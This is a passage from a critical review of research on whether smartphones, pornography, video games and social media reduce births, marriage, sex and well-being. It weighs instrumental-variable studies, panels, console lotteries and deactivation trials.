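Myers and Hooper suggest that smartphones could lower births by reducing time spent together, by making pornography easier to watch, or by making information about contraception and abortion easier to find. They couldn't link most of the relevant surveys to AT&T's coverage, so they describe national trends.

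Between 2003 and 2024, the time people aged 15 to 19 spent with friends in person fell from 141 minutes a day to 43. Most of that fall came after the years the researchers studied, and Dowd notes that the trend was quite flat while AT&T had its monopoly on the iPhone. The researchers roughly matched time diaries to coverage and estimated that the iPhone reduced teenagers' time with friends by 20.5%, but the sample was too small to rule out no effect (p = 0.23).

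Google searches for "porn" more than doubled as a share of all searches between 2007 and 2011. This shows rising interest, but not that anyone had less sex as a result. Dowd adds that the first iPhone's connection was too slow for streaming video and that people could already watch pornography on home computers.

Teenagers had the largest estimated fall in births, but they didn't have less sex, according to the survey Myers and Hooper use. Between 2002 and 2017–19, the share of women aged 15 to 19 who had had sex in the past month went from 24% to 25%, while the share who had used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84% to 94%. Among women aged 25 to 29, the share who had had sex in the past month fell from 75% to 61%. These figures suggest that better contraception explains much of the fall in teenage births, and that less sex matters more at older ages. A separate survey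 of high schools does show teenagers having less sex, but Myers and Hooper distrust it, partly because the share of schools taking part fell from 81% in 2011 to 40% in 2023.

The estimated effects were also similar for married (−3.9%) and unmarried women (−4.3%). If phones mainly kept people from meeting partners, births to unmarried women should have fallen much more.

### A tipping point among teenagers

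Phone prices fell gradually, while teenage births began to fall much faster around 2007. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, explain the difference with a model in which teenagers want to be wherever their friends are. Each teenager spends free time either meeting friends in person or in contact with them by phone, and compares two payoffs:

meeting in person = α(1 − m) + θ

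using the phone = β + δm − p

Here *m* is the share of peers who are on their phones, so 1 − *m* is the share available to meet. The parameters α and δ measure how much the presence of peers adds to each option. θ is a teenager's own taste for meeting in person, β is the usefulness of a phone without friends on it, and *p* is the phone's quality-adjusted price. A teenager picks the phone when its payoff is at least as large as the payoff from meeting in person.

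Hudson and Moscoso Boedo illustrate the model with α = 1, β = 1.5 and δ = 2. Suppose for simplicity that all teenagers are alike and θ is zero. At a price of 2, if everyone meets in person, meeting is worth 1 and the phone is worth −0.5, so nobody switches. If everyone is on the phone, meeting is worth 0 and the phone is worth 1.5, so nobody switches back. Both habits are stable, and which one prevails depends on history.

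Once the price falls below 0.5, the phone is worth more than 1 even to a teenager whose friends all meet in person. That teenager switches, which makes meeting less worthwhile for the others, and soon everyone is on the phone. In the full model, tastes differ, so the least sociable teenagers switch first and can lead the rest to switch at a price above 0.5. This sudden shift happens only if peer influence is large compared with the differences in taste. Otherwise, behaviour changes gradually.

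The model assumes that conceptions fall in proportion to the drop in time spent together. It also implies that taking away one teenager's phone won't bring back their old social life, because their friends are still on their phones. Deactivation experiments on individual users therefore can't test the model.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo place the tipping point in 2006–07, after the share of American teenagers with an ordinary cell phone had risen from 45% in late 2004 to 63% in autumn 2006. If those phones were enough to end the old pattern of teenage social life, it is unclear why the iPhone would have made so much difference in AT&T's counties, since teenagers on Verizon had cell phones too. If only iPhone owners count as being on the phone, the share in covered counties was around 15% even in 2011, so most peers would still have been available to meet. The model therefore gives little support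 to the large spillovers that Myers and Hooper need.

In the time diaries, in-person socializing among people aged 15 to 19 did fall, from 68 minutes a day in 2003 to 38 in 2019. (These figures count only time when socializing was the main activity, so they are lower than the figures for time with friends present.) Over the same period, leisure on computers, including games and social media, rose from 22 minutes a day to 96. Television fell far more than socializing, from 152 minutes to 72, as it had among the young men in Aguiar and colleagues' diaries. Unlike those young men, however, the teenagers also spent half an hour less a day socializing.

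### Mountains and mobile networks

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo offer better evidence than Myers and Hooper that the recession wasn't the main cause. In 19 high-income countries, teenage births typically fell by 2.2% a year before 2007–08 and by 6.9% a year afterwards. Australia avoided the recession, but its teenage birth rate, which had been roughly flat, began falling by about 7% a year. The declines in many countries probably share a cause, but the comparison can't show that it was smartphones.

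They used rugged terrain as an instrumental variable to test the effect of networks within the United States. Mountains make it expensive to lay cable and put up phone masts, so rugged counties got worse coverage for reasons unrelated to teenagers. Across 3,084 counties, they estimate that 10 percentage points more 4G coverage made the fall in the teenage birth rate between 2003 and 2018 9.8 percentage points larger. The same increase in home broadband made the fall 18.9 points larger.

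These estimates are sound only if mountains affect the change in births solely through networks. Rugged counties are also poorer, and births may fall more slowly in poor places regardless of phone coverage. Adjusting for income shrinks the 4G estimate by about 65% and the broadband estimate by 54%. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo leave income out because better networks can raise incomes, so adjusting for it would remove part of the real effect. That is reasonable, but they also acknowledge that terrain made these counties poorer before broadband arrived. The unadjusted estimates therefore probably include some of the effect of that earlier poverty.

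They get a much smaller effect when they follow the same counties from year to year. By that method, the entire spread of home broadband predicts a 4.6% fall in teenage births, compared with an actual fall of about 70%. The 4G effect disappears once they allow urban and rural counties to follow different trends. They explain that 4G reached cities first, so the adjustment removes most of the variation they need. But this also means they can't separate 4G from anything else that changed earlier in cities, which was Dowd's objection to the AT&T study.

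The replication for England and Wales uses 294 local authorities, all of them in England, and counts conceptions among girls under 18, including those that ended in abortion. Contraception is free there, so changes in American health insurance are unlikely to explain any shared pattern. Conceptions fell by 1.3% a year before 2007 and 8.9% a year from 2007 to 2020, close to the American pattern for births. The researchers estimate that 10 percentage points more 4G coverage in a local authority lowered conceptions there by about 5.7% over four years. This estimate is fragile because coverage data began only in 2017, and the researchers filled in the previous four years by assuming that coverage rose in a straight line from zero.

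Timing is also a problem in both countries. The researchers date 4G's arrival to December 2010 in the United States and 2013 in Britain, years after teenage births and conceptions had started to fall faster. Places with good 4G coverage may already have had better networks, but 4G can't have started the faster decline.

In *Wide and Shallow*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) extend the argument to adults. They propose that digital technology makes it easier to have many shallow connections, so people spend less time on the few deep ones that lead to marriage and children. In their model, keeping the relative price of phones at its 2007 level would have prevented 43% of the American fertility decline up to 2024. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how relationships form, much as the estimate for young men's working hours depended on the leisure model.

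They also estimate that full 4G coverage between the ages of 18 and 25 lowers the share of women who have ever married by 34 percentage points. For comparison, the married share of all Americans aged 25 to 44 fell by 10 points between 2003 and 2024. The measures differ, but an effect more than three times the national change is hard to believe.

### Why home broadband had different effects

Earlier studies of home broadband found effects in the opposite direction. Andriana Bellou (2015), in *The Impact of Internet Diffusion on Marriage Rates*, used differences in when and where Americans adopted broadband and found that it raised marriage rates among people aged 21 to 30. Her explanation is that the internet made it easier to find a suitable partner, which would make online contact a complement to marriage. She also found signs that the internet replaced introductions through family and friends.

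In *Does Broadband Internet Affect Fertility?* (2019), Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella studied Germany, where the layout of the old telephone network left some homes unable to get fast connections. Broadband increased births among highly educated women aged 25 and over, but not among less educated women. It also led more women to work from home or part-time, which may have made it easier to combine a career with children.

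These results can fit with the smartphone studies, because the technologies had different uses and affected people at different stages of life. A 32-year-old German with a job and a partner could use broadband to work from home with a baby, while a 17-year-old American could use a phone to look up contraception or talk to friends without leaving the house. Dating technology has also changed. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo cite a study of the dating app Tinder's spread through American colleges, which found more casual sex but no increase in long-term relationships.

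The studies may also conflict. Bellou found more marriages among people in their twenties, while *Wide and Shallow* estimates far fewer among people exposed to 4G at ages 18 to 25. Perhaps home computers helped people meet and phones kept them apart, but none of these studies compares the two technologies in the same people. Errors in one or more of the estimates could also explain the disagreement.

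People use smartphones for many things, so even a perfect experiment on phone coverage would measure only the combined effect of those uses on births. If births fell because teenagers used phones to learn where to get contraception, that would not be evidence that phones act as a superstimulus or harm relationships.

### Unintended births and wanted children

Myers and Hooper note that the national decline has been sharpest among young women and in unintended births. In Marginal Revolution's *New paper on the iPhone and fertility* (2026), Cowen asks how far people want teenage births to decline. A woman who avoided an unplanned birth at 17 in 2011 would lower that year's birth rate, but she may still have two children in her thirties and end up with just as large a family. A woman who wants children but never finds a partner would have fewer than she hoped for.

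We can't tell these two women apart from four years of county births. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo followed women by year of birth and found that those born in 1975 averaged 2.16 children by the end of their childbearing years. Women born in 1990 had averaged 1.62 by age 33, and at 2023 birth rates they would reach about 2.0. Their families would be smaller, but by much less than the collapse in teenage births might suggest. Birth records don't show how many of the missing births the women would have wanted.

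## Surveys and panels on pornography, sex and marriage

Studies of mobile networks can't separate pornography from everything else people do on a phone. Surveys can ask about it directly, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In the 2022 General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running national survey of American adults, 43% of men answered one question by saying they had seen an X-rated movie in the past year, while 65% said in answer to another that they had looked at pornography. *The Landscape of Pornography Use by Men in the United States* (Way, Grubbs and Kraus, 2026) cites both figures, along with studies in which the share of men who had watched in the past month ranges from 35% to 92%.

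Pornography takes up less time than games do. In one American sample, men averaged 68 minutes a week, and other studies put the average between 1.25 and 3 hours, compared with nearly four hours of games in young men's time diaries. Few men watch so much pornography that they have no time to date. If it displaces partners, it probably does so by providing sexual satisfaction that a partner otherwise would.

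### Young men, pornography and marriage

Malcolm and Naufal's *Are Pornography and Marriage Substitutes for Young Men?* (2014) examines whether pornography displaces marriage. In the simplest version of its economic model, men marry partly for sex, so cheaper pornography means fewer marriages. The fuller model makes no clear prediction, because cheaper pornography also makes life after a divorce more bearable, which makes marrying less risky, and because married men can watch it too.

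Malcolm and Naufal's data cover 1,512 men aged 18 to 35 who took part in the GSS in 2000, 2002 or 2004. Of these, 41% were married, and 7% (about 110) said they had visited a pornographic website in the past 30 days. Malcolm and Naufal cite an estimate that 87% of young men use pornography, so their "non-users" probably included many men who watched less often, watched offline or didn't want to admit it.

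They estimated the effect on a man's chance of being married in five ways, adjusting each time for age, income, education, full-time work, church attendance and moves since age 16.

| Method | Uses an instrument? | Estimated effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | No | −7 |
| Probit | No | −8 |
| Bivariate probit | Yes | −63 |
| Instrumental-variable probit | Yes | −123 |
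| Two-stage least squares | Yes | −532 |

A probability can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so the last two estimates are impossible if read as the effect of using pornography. Malcolm and Naufal express the results per 1% increase in the propensity to watch, so the largest appears as only 5.3%. The probit figures also extrapolate from a slope. For a switch from non-use to use, Malcolm and Naufal put the bivariate probit estimate at 40 points. The 532-point estimate needs no such conversion because two-stage least squares is linear.

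The trouble comes from the instrument, a ten-point scale of how urban a man's home area was. Malcolm and Naufal reasoned that pornography was easier to watch in cities, which had faster and cheaper internet access in those years. For each step towards the rural end, men were 0.4 points less likely to report watching pornography. The estimate of 532 implies that they were about 2.1 points more likely to be married. Two-stage least squares divides 2.1 by 0.4, which assumes that pornography accounts for the whole difference in marriage.

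But rural men may marry earlier because housing is cheaper or because their friends do, and single men may move to cities for work. Malcolm and Naufal acknowledge that the case for their instruments is weak on migration. They would have preferred to use local internet prices or the weather, but the GSS data identified only four broad regions.

The instrument also barely predicts pornography use. Economists usually want an F-statistic of at least 10 for the link between an instrument and the variable it is supposed to change. Malcolm and Naufal report 12.1, but that figure appears to cover their whole first-stage regression, including age and church attendance. For a single instrument, the F-statistic is the coefficient divided by its standard error, squared. Their appendix gives 0.0040 and 0.0022, which makes the F-statistic about 3.3. With a link this weak, a small chance difference in marriage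 rates can produce a very large estimate of pornography's effect.

The instrument for hours spent online was the education of a man's father. The same calculation gives a better F-statistic, about 9. However, a father's education can affect when his son marries in many ways unrelated to the internet.

Malcolm and Naufal then ran the bivariate model on other kinds of website. Visiting a sports or news site appeared to lower a man's chance of being married by 59 points, and visiting a health site by 57, compared with 63 for pornography. Religious sites appeared to raise it by 54. The results for sports, news and health sites are better read as a failed placebo test, since looking up health information can't make a man 57 points less likely to be married. Malcolm and Naufal instead took the slightly larger figure for pornography and the opposite result for religion as signs of a causal effect.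 But the religious result rests on only 4% of the sample, about 60 men, who may have been more inclined to marry in ways that church attendance doesn't capture.

Malcolm and Naufal still concluded in the abstract of the 2016 journal version that the effect appeared to be causal. The data support just the gap of 7 or 8 points from the simple regressions, which is significant only at the 10% level. Married men may have less privacy or less reason to watch, so marriage could lower pornography use, rather than pornography use making marriage less likely.

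### The 31% claim

A panel can at least show who watched pornography before marrying. Perry and Longest (2019), in *Does Pornography Use Reduce Marriage Entry During Early Adulthood?*, followed 1,691 Americans from their teens into early adulthood. They expected frequent viewers to be less likely to marry, partly because pornography might lead them to value marriage less. They found no relation among women. The relation among men was curved, with frequent viewers less likely to marry than moderate viewers but not significantly different from men who never watched.

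*The Impacts of Digital Technology on Human Relationships*, a 2026 report by Morell and Lawrence from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, cites this study for the claim that men who often watched pornography were 31% less likely to marry. The report doesn't specify the comparison group. Perry and Longest found no significant difference between these men and men who don't watch pornography, which is the comparison a reader would naturally assume. Their abstract supports a lower rate only in comparison with moderate viewers.

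How much less likely frequent viewers are to marry depends on the comparison group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 non-viewers marry, 52 of every 100 moderate viewers and 36 of every 100 frequent viewers. Frequent viewers are then 31% less likely to marry than moderate viewers but only 10% less likely than non-viewers, and in a small sample the second gap could easily be due to chance. The headline of The Christian Post's *Young men who watch a lot of porn* called such men less likely to marry but gave no comparison group.

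If pornography simply displaced marriage, men who never watch would marry most, and marriage would fall steadily with use. An arch, with marriage peaking at moderate use, doesn't fit that prediction. It could arise if men with little interest in dating are common among non-viewers and men who have trouble finding a partner are common among frequent viewers. Those frequent viewers would be using pornography to compensate for the lack of a partner.

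Samuel Perry, the University of Oklahoma sociologist who led the study, also tested whether pornography weakens the wish to marry. *Use of pornography among single men is linked to an increased desire* (Ellwood, 2020) reports his finding that single men who used it wanted marriage more. Men who want to marry don't always do so, but the finding fits poorly with the theory that easily available sexual alternatives make men lose interest in marriage.

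### Divorce after starting to watch

Perry and Cyrus Schleifer used GSS panels from 2006 to 2014 to follow 2,120 married Americans. In results Perry presented in 2016, people who began using pornography between interviews had an 11% chance of being divorced by the next survey period, compared with 6% for others. Among women, the figures were 16% and 6%. In the published version, the probability again roughly doubled, with an odds ratio of 2.19.

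The published study reports this association for both men and women, although only women had a lower risk of divorce after they stopped watching. The Institute for Family Studies' *How Our More Permissive Attitudes Toward Porn May Impact Marriage* instead repeats an earlier summary of the study, in which men's use had no significant effect on marital stability.

Perry and Schleifer used entropy balancing, the weighting method from the iPhone study, to make people who started watching pornography resemble those who didn't. The method can balance the groups only on what interviewers recorded. A man might start watching because his wife has moved into the spare room, or because he has already decided to leave, and interviewers who return years later wouldn't know which came first. The GSS also asks about an "X-rated movie", so some people who appear to have started may have been watching online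 all along and changed their minds about whether that counts.

The association was stronger among couples who had called themselves very happy at the start. This counts against the idea that only people in bad marriages turned to pornography, though some marriages may have gone bad after the first interview. The Institute for Family Studies' *Real Insights About Pornography and Marriage* presents the study as a clear advance on earlier research with small convenience samples. Perry and Schleifer also compared changes within the same people, but that estimate fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.07).

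Other panels give less consistent results. Perry told ElHage, in *Pornography Use and Relationship Quality*, that married people who watched between once a year and several times a month were more likely to separate later than those who never watched, but those who watched weekly or more were not significantly more likely to. Few married people watched that often, so the second result may reflect a lack of data. *Pornography Use and Romantic Breakup* (Perry and Davis, 2017), which covered romantic breakups in general, found that the likelihood of a breakup rose more steadily with frequency of use.

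The best case for an effect within marriage is Perry's *Does Viewing Pornography Reduce Marital Quality Over Time?* (2017), which uses interviews from 2006 and 2012. Husbands who watched more pornography in 2006 reported lower marital quality in 2012, even after Perry adjusted for marital quality and sexual satisfaction in 2006. Wives who watched more did not report lower quality. Pornography use was the second strongest predictor of later marital quality in the model. People who watched often in 2006 already differed from those who didn't, so unmeasured differences could still explain the result.

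### Satisfaction, disapproval and watching together

The largest body of research concerns people's satisfaction with their partners and sex lives. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 50 studies, Paul Wright and colleagues concluded that pornography had an overall negative effect on men's sexual and relationship satisfaction. They found no such association for women. The results were in the same direction across surveys, panels and experiments, but most of the studies questioned people only once.

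Critics of this literature complained that many researchers asked only about harm, so they could find only harm or no effect. Perry (*Pornography and Relationship Quality*, 2020) responded by using 30 national surveys whose questions about relationships had nothing to do with pornography. He ran 57 tests for married people and 29 for unmarried people. In nearly all of them, pornography use was either associated with lower relationship quality or unrelated to it, and most of the significant associations were small.

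According to an extract published by the campaign group Fight the New Drug, about 52% of the tests for unmarried people (15 of 29) were significantly negative and none were positive. Chance alone would produce one or two. The tests overlap, because the same people answered many of the questions, but the pattern is too consistent to be an accident. Perry does not claim that pornography caused it.

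Pornography use may both reduce sexual satisfaction and result from dissatisfaction. Jochen Peter and Patti Valkenburg reported both effects in a panel of more than 1,000 Dutch adolescents and young adults. Morell and Lawrence cite the study as evidence that pornography reduced participants' satisfaction with their sex lives, while Perry cites it as evidence that people turn to pornography when they are dissatisfied. If both are true, displacement and compensation would reinforce each other.

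Much of the unhappiness may come from people's disapproval of their own pornography use. *Why porn's negative personal consequences are often really about religion* (Religion News Service, 2020) shows almost no difference in happiness with life or marriage between people who watch pornography and people who don't among Americans who never attend church. Among those who attend more than once a week, people who watch are noticeably less happy with both. Perry told ElHage that the link between pornography and worse marriages was also stronger among religious people.

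Church attendance is only a rough measure of disapproval, but many people do seem to watch pornography against their own principles. Malcolm and Naufal note that 67% of young men consider it acceptable. If 87% use it, at least 20% use it without considering it acceptable. Pornography may harm a marriage without displacing it, because the husband feels guilty or his wife regards his viewing as a kind of infidelity.

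Perry and Schleifer found the opposite pattern for divorce, which was more strongly associated with pornography use among the less religious. Devout couples may suffer more from pornography and still be less willing to divorce, so it would be risky to infer from either result alone that religious belief makes pornography more or less harmful.

It also matters whether people watch pornography alone. Amanda Maddox, Galena Rhoades and Howard Markman (2011), in *Viewing Sexually-Explicit Materials Alone or Together*, surveyed 1,291 unmarried Americans in relationships. People who never watched reported better relationships on every measure than people who watched alone. Those who watched only with their partner were more committed and more sexually satisfied than those who watched alone. The only difference between them and people who never watched was that they were unfaithful more often.

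Shared viewing could complement sex with a partner, which a superstimulus account would not predict. But a good relationship may instead explain the shared viewing, because couples who are already comfortable with each other may be more willing to watch together, as Perry points out when discussing similar findings for women.

### Asking people to stop

Random assignment would settle some of these arguments, and at least one study has used it to test effects on relationships. *A Love That Doesn't Last* (2012), by Nathaniel Lambert and colleagues, randomly assigned students in relationships to give up either pornography or a favourite food for three weeks. Because both groups had to exercise self-control, the comparison isolates the effect of pornography better than if the second group had given up nothing. At the end, the students who gave up pornography reported more commitment to their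 partners.

The trial had 20 participants, ten in each group. At that size, a simple comparison of averages reaches statistical significance only if the difference is at least about 0.9 SD, far larger than the differences in most surveys. A trial this small will usually miss a true effect of ordinary size, and its estimates of any effects it does detect tend to be too large. The students also knew what they had given up, and those who had avoided pornography for three weeks for a study about relationships may well have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

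Perry counts the study among the evidence that pornography affects relationships, but also quotes a review that criticizes this and other studies for assuming harm and then confirming it. The study is weak evidence for or against such an effect.

In a larger trial, David Fernandez, Daria Kuss and Mark Griffiths (2023) randomly assigned 176 students who regularly used pornography either to abstain for seven days or to carry on. They found no overall effect on craving, mood or other signs of withdrawal. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary users are dependent on pornography as they might be on a drug, but the trial did not test whether they would go on more dates without it. Researchers would have to follow several hundred single people for many months to find that out, and would need a way to check that those asked to abstain had done so.

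### Less sex among young adults

Americans have less sex than they used to. The share of adults aged 18 to 64 who had sex weekly fell from 55% in 1990 to 37% in 2024, according to General Social Survey figures that Morell and Lawrence take from the Institute for Family Studies. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share who had gone a year without sex doubled from 12% in 2010 to 24% in 2024.

An earlier analysis of the same survey by Peter Ueda and colleagues (2020) found that sexual inactivity rose from 18.9% to 30.9% among men aged 18 to 24 between 2000–02 and 2016–18. Among people aged 25 to 34, it rose from 7% to about 14% for men and 13% for women. Part of the reason is that couples have sex more regularly than single people, and fewer young people live with a partner. The share of people aged 18 to 29 living with a partner fell from 42% to 32% between 2014 and 2024.

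Morell and Lawrence count pornography among the causes, but the timing only partly supports them. The share of American homes with an internet connection rose from 26% in 1998 to 71% in 2010, yet the share of young adults who went without sex stayed near 15% until about 2010. So online pornography was already cheap and private for most young people before inactivity rose. Smartphones then made it even easier to watch, and the iPhone study's search data fit that timing better.

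In GSS data on 14,193 men from 1973 to 2010, which Way and colleagues review, pornography users reported more sexual partners than non-users. An interest in sex could easily lead a man to both, so this doesn't show that pornography helps men find partners. But it suggests that the typical user hasn't given up on sex, even if some heavy users have.

Scott South and Lei Lei's *Why Are Fewer Young Adults Having Casual Sex?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate how much each of several causes contributed to the decline. It examines casual sex among people aged 18 to 23 who were not in a relationship, using data from a national panel of families. Between 2007 and 2017, the share who had had sex in the past month fell from 38% to 24% among men and from 31% to 22% among women.

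South and Lei attributed about a third of the fall among men to less frequent drinking, about a quarter to more computer gaming and a little over a tenth to more men living with their parents. Among women, less frequent drinking accounted for about a quarter of the fall, and gaming did not contribute significantly. South and Lei found no evidence that internet use, television or young people's finances explained the fall.

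A calculation of this kind, called a decomposition, multiplies how much a habit has changed by how strongly it goes with the outcome. Suppose the share of single men who play games every day rose from 20% to 40%, and that daily players were 17.5 percentage points less likely than other men to have had casual sex. Multiplying the 20-point rise by 0.175 gives 3.5 points, which is a quarter of the 14-point fall. (These gaming figures are hypothetical.)

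The multiplication is correct, but it treats the 17.5-point gap as the effect of gaming. If the whole gap is compensation, gaming's true contribution is zero, yet the decomposition still gives a quarter. Adjusting for income, schooling and other habits helps only to the extent that those measures capture why some men stay in more than others.

The shares attributed to different habits are also hard to separate. A student who stops going to parties drinks less, has fewer chances of casual sex and has more free evenings for games. A decomposition attributes the lost sex partly to less drinking and partly to more gaming, although neither caused it. But if he stopped going because of a new game, some of the third attributed to drinking should be attributed to gaming, and gaming's estimated share of a quarter is too low.

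## Experiments that give people games or take away social media

Surveys of young men can't show whether games kept them at home or filled evenings they would have spent there anyway. A clean test would be to give out games at random. Japanese retailers unintentionally came close to this during the pandemic, when the Nintendo Switch and then the PlayStation 5 (PS5) ran short and they held lotteries to decide who could buy one.

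### Console lotteries in Japan

Egami, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022*, surveyed people aged 10 to 69 in five rounds between December 2020 and March 2022. Of 97,602 responses, 8,192 came from people who had entered a lottery for the chance to buy a console, 1,773 for a Switch and 6,419 for a PS5. About 52% of the Switch entrants and 22% of the PS5 entrants had won.

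The survey measured psychological distress over the past 30 days with six questions and life satisfaction with five. The table gives the estimated improvements in standard deviations.

| | Less distress, Switch | Less distress, PS5 | More life satisfaction, PS5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the lottery | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Owning the console | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Having played it in the past month | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

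The first row compares winners with losers, whether or not the winners bought a console. The other rows estimate the effect of owning a console by using winning as an instrumental variable, which essentially means dividing the effect of winning by the difference in ownership between winners and losers. For the Switch, this turns 0.18 into 0.60, which implies that winning raised ownership by only about 30 percentage points. Many losers must have already had a Switch or found one elsewhere, since 62% of all entrants had one at home.

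That division assumes that winning improved people's mood only by putting a console in their home. If some winners were just pleased to have won, or some losers were still annoyed, the estimated effect of the Switch includes that feeling multiplied by more than three. The modest effect of winning is the safer figure.

Lottery winners played video games for about half an hour a day longer than losers did, without spending more time on phone games. Egami and colleagues estimate that an extra hour of play a day lowered distress by 0.20 SD, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.40. The benefit shrank once people played for more than three hours a day, but this doesn't show that long hours do harm. The lotteries added between zero and four hours of play a day, so the results don't cover someone who goes from hardly playing to playing all day.

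The Switch had larger benefits for adolescents and people who had not been gamers, while the PS5 had larger benefits for adults, men and the most committed gamers. This may be because people often play the Switch in the same room as family or friends, whereas a typical PS5 game suits one person alone. The Switch may therefore have complemented family life, but the study's outcomes did not include time spent together.

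The lotteries weren't perfect experiments. People who entered more often were more likely to win, and the odds varied between shops and over time. The researchers adjusted for the number of entries but didn't know how many times winners had lost before winning. About 41% of the people they approached didn't respond. But winners and losers were similar in nearly all their recorded characteristics, and there was no detectable difference in their well-being before the lotteries.

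In an ordinary regression on the same survey, people who gamed more were significantly *more* distressed in two of the five estimates, even after adjustment for a long list of characteristics. The estimates based on the lotteries had the opposite sign, with more gaming leading to less distress. Compensation would produce this pattern if distressed people turn to games and the games then make them feel somewhat better. This is a good reason to distrust claims that games cause unhappiness when they rest on surveys showing that gamers are unhappy.

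But the lotteries provide little evidence about displacement, because the researchers didn't measure what winners gave up for their extra half hour. In 2020 and 2021, people also had fewer social events to give up. Egami and colleagues similarly point out that gaming can't reduce exercise among people who aren't getting any, and they think their estimates may be higher than in normal times.

### Play logs

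Other researchers have compared people's reported well-being with logs of what they actually played, because players often misjudge their own hours. In *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (2021), Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski found the relation described in the title. Vuorre, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) later found no association and concluded that time spent playing was unlikely to affect well-being.

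The second result need not contradict the lotteries, because the two designs compare different things. A play log covers people who already have the game, so it can help show whether an extra hour matters to an existing player. The lotteries show what happens when someone who wants a scarce console gets one during a pandemic. A person could benefit a lot from having a game to play but very little from the tenth hour of it. Even an accurate log can't show why someone played more in a given week. A player who is off work with flu, for example, may play more and feel worse because of the illness.

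### Four weeks without Facebook

Social media trials usually take the product away, because most people who want it already have it. The best-known trial, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), tested the effect of deactivating Facebook for the four weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2018. The researchers advertised to 1.9 million users and randomized 2,897.

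Deactivating Facebook reduced people's total time online. They spent more time watching television alone and more time socializing with family and friends. Facebook had therefore been displacing some time with other people, but also other screen time, as games seem to have done among young men. People who quit also knew less about the news, held less polarized political views and reported greater well-being.

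After the trial, the people who had quit Facebook used it much less than those who hadn't, and they put a lower value on having it. This matters for the superstimulus argument because, if heavy use had simply reflected how much people enjoyed Facebook, a month without it should have left them keen to return. Some may have found that they had been using it largely out of habit, or they may have lost touch with the groups and conversations that had made it worth opening.

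### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

Two of the same economists later ran a far larger version with researchers from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The outside academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and text. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off one platform for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week. Both groups therefore knew the study was about deactivation, and the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks without the platform.

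| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users invited | 10.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Fall in daily use of the platform's app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Fall in daily use of all phone apps | 9 minutes | No significant change |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |

Most people paid to stay off the platform for the full six weeks complied. On a typical day, 15 to 20% of them used it, compared with about 90% of the control group. The measure of emotional state combined three questions about how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram effect was smaller and not statistically significant after a correction for the many other outcomes in the study.

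For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improved well-being by an average of 0.27 SD. Giving up Facebook improved it by about a fifth as much. The estimated effect of owning a Switch is more than twice the average for psychological treatments, which is another reason to be suspicious of that estimate.

More than a quarter of participants let the researchers track their app use, and these data are more informative about displacement. People who quit Facebook moved about three quarters of the time they saved to other apps, and people who quit Instagram moved all of it. They spread this time thinly across Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps. Those who quit Facebook spent about nine fewer minutes a day on their phones, and some of that time may have gone to television or sleep rather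 than friends.

Participants in the 2018 trial reported a larger shift to offline life. They may have overestimated it, since people are bad at estimating how they spend their time. The pandemic may also explain some of the difference, because it was keeping many people apart in autumn 2020. Phone tracking would also miss someone who used to read Facebook on a laptop and now went out instead. Still, the metered figures deserve more weight than participants' recollections, and they suggest that these platforms compete mainly with other apps.

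The effects may be larger than average in some groups. Among women aged 18 to 24, quitting Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group of Instagram users. Quitting Facebook had a larger effect among people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results are tentative and need further testing.

The trial also left out the people a superstimulus would affect most. Anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to give up Facebook was ineligible, which excluded the kind of user critics worry about. Only about one in 530 invited users ended up in the study.

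### Why the smaller trials disagree

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated improvements ranged from 0.02 SD in a one-week trial with 151 people to 0.47 SD in another with 140. Estimates from trials this small can vary widely by chance. The average, weighted toward the more precise trials, was 0.11 SD, nearly twice the Facebook estimate from 2020. Small trials that find no effect may also be less likely to be published, which would inflate the average.

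The direction of the effect is more consistent than its size. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a meta-analysis of randomized trials, reports that symptoms improved and describes an earlier review in which depression fell significantly in five of seven trials. Some of these trials banned a platform outright and others only limited its use, and both approaches had mixed results.

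Allcott and colleagues also applied the usual survey and panel methods to data from the 2020 trial. The resulting estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This should also lower confidence in the panel studies on pornography and marriage, since there is no large trial to check them against.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

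People who quit one app may move to another, so a stronger test is to remove them all. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users who agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a laptop. One group started immediately and the other started two weeks later.

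Only 266 people set up the block, and 119 (25.5%) kept it on for at least 10 of the 14 days. Even so, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161 in the first group, compared with a fall from 336 to 322 in the waiting group.

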